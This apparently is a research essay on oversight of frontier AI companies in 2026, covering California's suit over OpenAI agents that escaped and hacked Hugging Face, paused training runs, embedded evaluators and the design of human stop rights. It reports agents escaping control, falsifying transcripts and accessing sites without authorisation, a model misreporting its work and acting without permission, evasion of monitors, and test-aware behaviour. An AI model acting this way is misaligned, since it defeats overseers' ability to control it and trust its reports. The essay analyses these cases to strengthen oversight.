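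The dismissals can affect oversight even if OpenAI's account of them is accurate. A researcher who finds a problem considers what could happen to her if she raises it, and she has no more access to the evidence behind the dismissals than the public has. If she now thinks her chance of losing her job for speaking up is 5% instead of 1%, her expected loss is five times as large. The company could reduce that fear by letting an independent body, such as the board's committee, examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the private details.

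### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it. He argues that this made OpenAI a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

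In its complaint, Bonta's office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested any of these claims. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

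Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's incidents support his claim that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, though other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took enough care.

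Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was and how quickly staff stopped it. Companies that search their records more carefully will also find more incidents. If the case goes ahead, internal messages could show who saw the traffic in May, whom they told, and whether anyone with the power to halt the tests heard about it.

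Bonta also has a stake in the answer because he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring. The company is at fault if managers kept his 2025 safeguards from working, but part of the fault lies in the agreement if the committee's powers never covered the tests in which the agents escaped.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

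The argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may achieve nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the general problem, in which such a company could lose years of work and its place among the leading companies without making the world any safer. Bouvard and Lee's model of racing financial firms has the same structure, since each firm gives up careful checks because its rivals have done so. There is also some merit in replacing a promise that a company would probably break with one that it might keep.

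But an unconditional pledge helped whoever had to say no, because a safety officer needed to show only that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new rule, she also has to win an argument about how far ahead the company is, against colleagues who want to continue. That question has no clear answer, because nobody outside a rival company knows exactly what it is about to release.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching a competitor, but its own leaders decide whether the company has met them.

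### What the companies stopped in 2026

The best evidence that someone inside these companies has the power to stop things is that the companies stopped several in 2026. OpenAI's cases are better documented.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reported reason | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some work on its Astra model, August | Staff could not rule out Critical hacking ability | All work that did not meet stricter security rules |
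| Training of models for release, August | A general tightening of safeguards | Two weeks, with its largest planned run also on hold |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet during training | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | One planned release |

Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did so six months after withdrawing its pledge, so its willingness to pause evidently did not depend on the pledge alone.

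Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the first stop after an internal evaluation under its safety framework, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Glaese told reporters that people could not continue their work until they met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

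### Whether the Critical rule worked as written

The Astra case also tested a rule that OpenAI had written in advance. The 2025 framework required the company to halt all further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It wrote in the May 2026 document that it had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, because it regarded the assessment as preliminary.

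OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in the same month. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and two days later it began to release the model to selected customers. The release could still have complied with the rule if OpenAI had by then specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. It said its new safeguards were tougher than the old ones, and the August pauses support that. But under the 2025 framework, the chief executive had to obey the rule and also had the final say on changing it, subject to the board. Such a rule can do little to restrain a company that no longer wants to be careful, though it can guide one that does.

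### Working decision rights or reactions to publicity

All these stops came after the Hugging Face incident became public, which suggests that publicity mattered. But OpenAI's models also became better at hacking over the same months, so the timing alone doesn't establish this. A company with sound decision rights would stop more often as its models grew more dangerous, even without outside scrutiny.

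The September pause shows both influences. OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem on 20 September, before any outsider complained, and the company stopped far more than the one training run involved. However, an Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Senior managers probably had both the monitoring result and the disclosure in mind.

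The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of a working internal check. No public incident involved the model. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns after tests in which the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. Jain, the interim head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the number of decisions that change after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of emergency stops, and the Astra decision would count as one that changed.

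OpenAI also gave up fairly little by pulling the model. The previous Astra model was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to pull it. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when appearing cautious was also useful.

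Shelving such a model is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a company has working decision rights. Suppose a company with working decision rights would shelve the model 80% of the time, and one that acts mainly to protect its reputation would do so 40% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of working decision rights at about 67% after learning that the company shelved the model.

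Outsiders would learn more from a case in which a safety officer or the board's committee stopped something the chief executive wanted to continue, but no published account of the 2026 stops describes one. That may be because the advisers persuade managers early, which would be a good sign, or because they object only when managers already agree. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing how often the advisory group recommended against a step and what Altman then decided.

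*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post by Altman and others, reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. In the post, OpenAI proposes that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. If rivals had to stop at the same point, a safety officer's refusal would put her own company at much less of a disadvantage, and the argument that led Anthropic to withdraw its pledge would be much weaker. As of 1 December 2026, OpenAI had left open where the first threshold would be and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

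## Outside assessors of AI companies

OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on thresholds to pass before building more capable models. Somebody would have to judge whether a company had passed. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outsiders who might make that judgment. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic now has six. OpenAI calls its outsiders "embedded assessors", although critics say their access is much narrower than an employee's.

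### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main clauses. Each company agreed to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
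2. empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model with an external auditor added. The arrangement's most useful part is that the assessor reports findings straight to the directors, so a chief executive can't easily soften them.

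Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet and work out standards themselves. The Accord's four clauses set no deadline, require nobody to publish anything, and give no assessor the power to halt a model.

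Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and so would gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and agree with it to leave the main risks out of scope.

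Another weakness in the third clause's wording is that the assessor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. If a company designs a monitor to examine 1% of its AI agents' actions, and the monitor does so, the control passes. An assessor who thinks 1% is far too little would need permission to judge the design as well.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

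An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Unless a law like this also has someone else choose and pay the auditor, the developer will do both, as listed companies do with their financial auditors.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the assessors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been optional, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. Under these versions, the state would have controlled who could do the work, but developers would still have chosen their own assessors and could have expected to pay them. Legal protection makes a certificate more valuable, which gives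 developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators at the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, were working there. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

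Anthropic's staff may share information with the embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, meaning how the company builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question depends on them. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else.

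METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms are better than those the companies first sought. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of assessors will receive more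 information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's team is also smaller. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he still preferred the arrangement to having none. Six people who each read 50 test transcripts a day would need 470 working days to read the 141,000 that Anthropic searched that summer, so METR's team will have to sample or rely on software.

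### How METR and Anthropic have handled disagreements

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, and two of those reviews suggest how the new terms may work. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which it wrote expecting Anthropic to change the report. An appendix sets out the differences, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. Readers can't make this comparison with the PCAOB's findings, because its drafts are secret.

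The other review came out on 5 November 2026. After spending about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

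McCandlish's second reason is good if faster progress is itself the danger. But it also shows how much a redaction category can cover, since the public learned the conclusion but little of the evidence and had to trust METR. This review was separate from the embedded programme, so Anthropic's new categories may be narrower.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. Each of its four assessors has a different task:

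- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. A team of six will spend four months on whether training encouraged this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
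- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work, though he welcomes it. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining shows some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, a client that might make another offer.

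Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If a researcher mentions that her team reran a safety test until the model passed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, for example from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the researcher said. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, which are often wrong. But it also makes Apollo most dependent on OpenAI's cooperation when the evidence is a conversation, and people often mention a problem long before they write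 it down.

### The two programmes compared

The table applies the same questions to both companies. The entries on OpenAI's redactions and disagreements describe Apollo's terms.

| Question | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee, but accepts free use of models | The same for METR; no reported terms for the other three |
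| What systems can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, depending on the task |
| Which staff can they talk to? | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Apollo and Transluce work with staff approved in advance |
| Can they publish? | Yes, without approval | Apollo will publish two reports and Goodfire some findings |
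| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| What happens if they disagree? | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how a redaction or a refusal to confirm something limits its conclusions |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in the access to staff they give assessors. OpenAI may offer more than Anthropic in one respect, since ITPro quotes it as saying that assessors can receive material including source code if their task requires it. Management chose the assessor at both companies, and neither company has said that an assessor can stop a training run or a release.

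### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

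Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to the magazine, OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

Access to messages matters because official documents often leave out what people knew, as the emails at Wells Fargo showed. The rule about unapproved staff may also discourage people from approaching an assessor, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whatever its reasons.

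OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

No accepted standard covers embedded evaluations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" outside access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. OpenAI still had existing work to start from. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR had also published its proposals, which included private interviews with staff, and Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier. Altman's promise also supplied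 a simple test, in which OpenAI could list what an employee doing the same work can see and explain each item it withholds from an assessor.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers its assessors credible and its questions worthwhile, but he does not think it meets Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the September promise. OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the Accord specifies so little about access that almost any outside assessment would satisfy it.

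### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how limited access and time affect an assessment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice.

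OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their study did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not who at OpenAI should have noticed earlier or whether the repairs would work. METR itself had estimated in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

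The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. If all three had done nothing but read transcripts for ten hours a day on site, they would have had about eight minutes for each. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated.

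Extra time improved the results. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts on that visit, after they had complained of gaps.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the researchers to publish 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. The researchers wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

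METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Its work also relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR was unusually frank in writing that these two concerns had affected its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission makes METR more believable, but it also means readers can't rule out that a fully independent investigator would have written a harsher report.

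### The proposal for "frontier AI auditing"

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify the leading AI companies' safety and security claims, and would judge the companies' practices against relevant standards. The experts would examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally and how the company makes safety decisions. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could expect more work under such a system.

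The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
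| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels make it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a full audit. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though six people may be too few to cover the whole company. OpenAI's assessors will see much confidential material, but each covers only part of the problem, and none is assigned to judge how OpenAI makes decisions. Under either programme, the public still has to assume that the company isn't deliberately hiding something, because no audit can yet reach AAL-4.

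Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A company may change a model or its safeguards within weeks, so an auditor should state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions are no longer met. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI can detect deceptive reasoning because its models write out that reasoning in readable form. If OpenAI later trains a model whose reasoning is harder to read, the conclusion should lapse even if the report is only a month old.

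To protect independence, the proposal would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation if needed. The PCAOB's recent loss of staff and budget suggests that such a body would need secure funding, since the companies it indirectly restrains would also have political allies.

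### Comparing these arrangements with the Gujarat reforms

The Gujarat reforms combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy. AI companies have nothing like random assignment for their outside assessors, and only parts of the other three measures.

Both companies picked their own assessors, and Reuters notes that experts see this as a threat to independence. Assigning assessors at random would be hard at present. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could sample chimney emissions, while METR appears in both companies' programmes because so few organisations can do its kind of work. Those few are not interchangeable, since SecureBio's expertise is in biological weapons and Goodfire's is in the inner workings of models. Fixed terms might achieve some of the same effect. If a company had to keep its assessor for three years, it could not reward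 a gentle report by renewing the contract or punish a harsh one by ending it.

METR's funding already makes it more independent than the Gujarat auditors, because the money comes from donors. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of that. Donors can have opinions about AI, though, so their money doesn't guarantee neutrality. A company can also still refuse METR access to its systems, and METR can't do risk assessments without that access. A legal right of entry would therefore do more to secure an AI assessor's independence than paying it from a central pool.

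Outsiders could check some AI assessments by repeating them, much as the colleges in Gujarat re-sampled chimneys. Suppose METR's software clears 10,000 transcripts, but 5% of them contain misbehaviour it missed. A second team that carefully read 60 of the cleared transcripts, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The team would need the same confidential access as METR, because heavy redactions prevent anyone from checking with public information. For other questions, there is nothing to re-measure. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, and the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

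Nobody pays outside assessors according to how accurate they are. For the gravest risks this would hardly be possible, since a prediction about a rare disaster may go untested for years. Paying per problem found would encourage assessors to exaggerate. Paying for accuracy could work for narrower tasks with clear answers, such as finding ways around a monitoring system. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new weaknesses in October 2026. A METR exercise at Anthropic had done the same in March. In such work the assessor can demonstrate each weakness, so the company can't dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

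These results, and the finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, are evidence that assessors a company has chosen will still publish findings it does not welcome. They are weaker evidence about what the assessors leave out, because outsiders see only the finished reports.

The most serious difference from Gujarat comes after the report is finished. Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory, but under the Accord an assessor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. When METR reported how fast Anthropic was accelerating, McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised the company's own report, with new safety measures. Anthropic alone would decide whether to slow down, though METR could publish its concern about the pace.

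## How to design and test a human decision right over an automated system

After an outside assessor reports, someone inside the AI company still has to decide whether to stop. A lender or hospital that uses an automated system also needs someone to make that decision. That person's chances of preventing harm depend on the process around the decision, which the organisation can design and test.

Most of these processes are loops with four steps. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. The agent prepares a payment, monitoring software flags it if it looks unusual, and a finance officer allows or blocks it. An engineer then corrects the agent so that it doesn't prepare the same bad payment again. The table shows where each of the four premises enters the loop and gives an invented probability that each holds if the earlier ones do.

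| Premise | What has to happen | Chance | Bad payments stopped if this premise always held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | The monitor flags the bad payment | 0.8 | 27% |
| Recognition | The officer realises that it is bad | 0.6 | 36% |
| Motive | She decides to block it | 0.5 | 43% |
| Force | The block takes effect before the money leaves | 0.9 | 24% |

The four chances multiply to 0.216, so the loop stops about 22% of bad payments. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 27%, while an officer who always acted on what she knew would double it. Companies may still prefer to buy the monitor, because software is easier to change than people's reasons for staying quiet.

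The engineer's correction matters because a faulty system repeats its mistakes. Even if a check stopped 90% of bad payments, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five identical attempts got through.

### What a second reviewer adds

A company might add a second officer with the same chances. If the two fail independently and either can block a payment, they would stop 38.5% of bad payments. If the second officer fails in the same cases as the first, she adds nothing. Most pairs are somewhere in between. Two officers who rely on the same monitor, answer to the same manager and use the same blocking system, but judge each alert separately, would stop about 30%. If both had to agree to block a payment, two independent officers would stop only 5%, far fewer than one officer would alone.

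Hospitals have long used second reviewers, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) watched 298 nurses give medicines to children in hospital. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, reports that these nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's answer or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

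A second check can fail to catch errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who observed children's wards called the second signature "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday.

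The wider evidence on whether double checks work is inconclusive. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference of about one error per 1,200 medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

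In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original prescription and doesn't see her colleague's answer until she has her own. The second finance officer would likewise start from the invoice and the delivery record, not from a screen showing the first officer's approval. Ideally, the two officers would also have different managers.

### Planted errors

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 10 of them are bad. If the monitor flags 8 of the bad ones and also 2% of the good ones, the officer has to read roughly 208 alerts to find 8 bad payments. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. It affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate it.

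Airports test baggage screeners by planting images of threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the method. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat and promptly notifies her when she has found a planted one. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

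Experiments suggest that planting targets improves detection as well as measuring it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, adding extra displays that always contained a target raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The students seem to have come to expect the planted letters and to have looked first at similar shapes. In another experiment, when the researchers planted only one of two target letters, detection of the other did not improve.

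A company that plants only false suppliers may therefore train its officer to find only false suppliers. The students' task was also much easier than most reviews, because they looked for simple shapes and even the "rare" letters appeared in 10% or 20% of ordinary displays.

Planted errors lose their value when reviewers can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate planted images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average detection rate at that airport was 88%, but people can score well on such images by looking for bad editing.

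American undercover tests had much worse results. In 2015, Homeland Security staff posing as passengers got weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials, as Fortune (2015) reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the testers were in another country and tried to get past the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray. But a high score on planted images doesn't show that the rest of a checkpoint works. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office at Homeland Security told Congress that it had run four rounds of covert tests since 2014 and was still finding "persistent and troubling problems".

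A test also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. According to GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, a report by the audit office of Congress, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made only limited efforts to fix or analyse what its own tests found. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes TSA officials as saying that local security directors didn't have to adopt the fixes testers recommended. After the 2015 failure, the agency changed its training and procedures. A source quoted by Good Morning America said results two years later were still poor but somewhat better.

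The lender whose reviewer overturned 2 recommendations in 1,000 could use the same method. If it planted 50 bad recommendations over a year and she caught 30, her true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 46% and 74%. Someone outside her department should design the test cases, vary them, and withdraw any she misses before a customer receives money. The score would measure her ability to spot bad recommendations more than her willingness to reject them, because rejecting a real loan may anger the sales manager, a risk she doesn't face with a planted one once the lender reveals the test.

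### Stop drills

Planted errors don't test whether a person can stop the system, because nobody has to halt anything. In a stop drill, the person on duty receives a realistic, unannounced alert, decides what to do and gives the command, while an observer times every stage. The clock should run from the first sign of trouble until the system has stopped. If halting the real system would hurt someone, as in a hospital, the drill can use a copy.

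A delay of a few minutes in stopping an automated system can cause large losses. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. At that rate, waiting 20 minutes for an executive's permission would cost about $200 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes this case. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had assumed, with little evidence, that ordinary human oversight prevents severe harm.

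Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to test their stops under independent observation, or admit that they have never used or tested them. They support this with analogies and cite no trial showing that organisations that hold drills stop real failures sooner. Still, a drill can reveal ordinary faults, such as a phone number that no longer works. A company can defeat the purpose of a drill by announcing it in advance, holding it on a quiet Sunday, or testing only the switch and not the person who must decide to use it.

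### Triggers fixed in advance

After the stock market crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic, because the exchange settled the question beforehand. An AI company could similarly decide in advance that any unauthorised internet access during training stops the run. An employee who sees such access then only has to show that it happened, so she risks less by saying no.

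"Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it," Rosenbacke and colleagues write, because somebody still has to define a rule's trigger, measure it and verify that it has been reached. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, lowered its measured risk by changing an assumption about depositors, without selling any bonds. A company can also set a trigger so high that it is never reached, or so low that it keeps halting safe work until staff learn to ignore it. It therefore helps if someone other than the managers under review takes the measurement, and if every override is recorded with the name of the person who made it and a written reason.

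### A default of no

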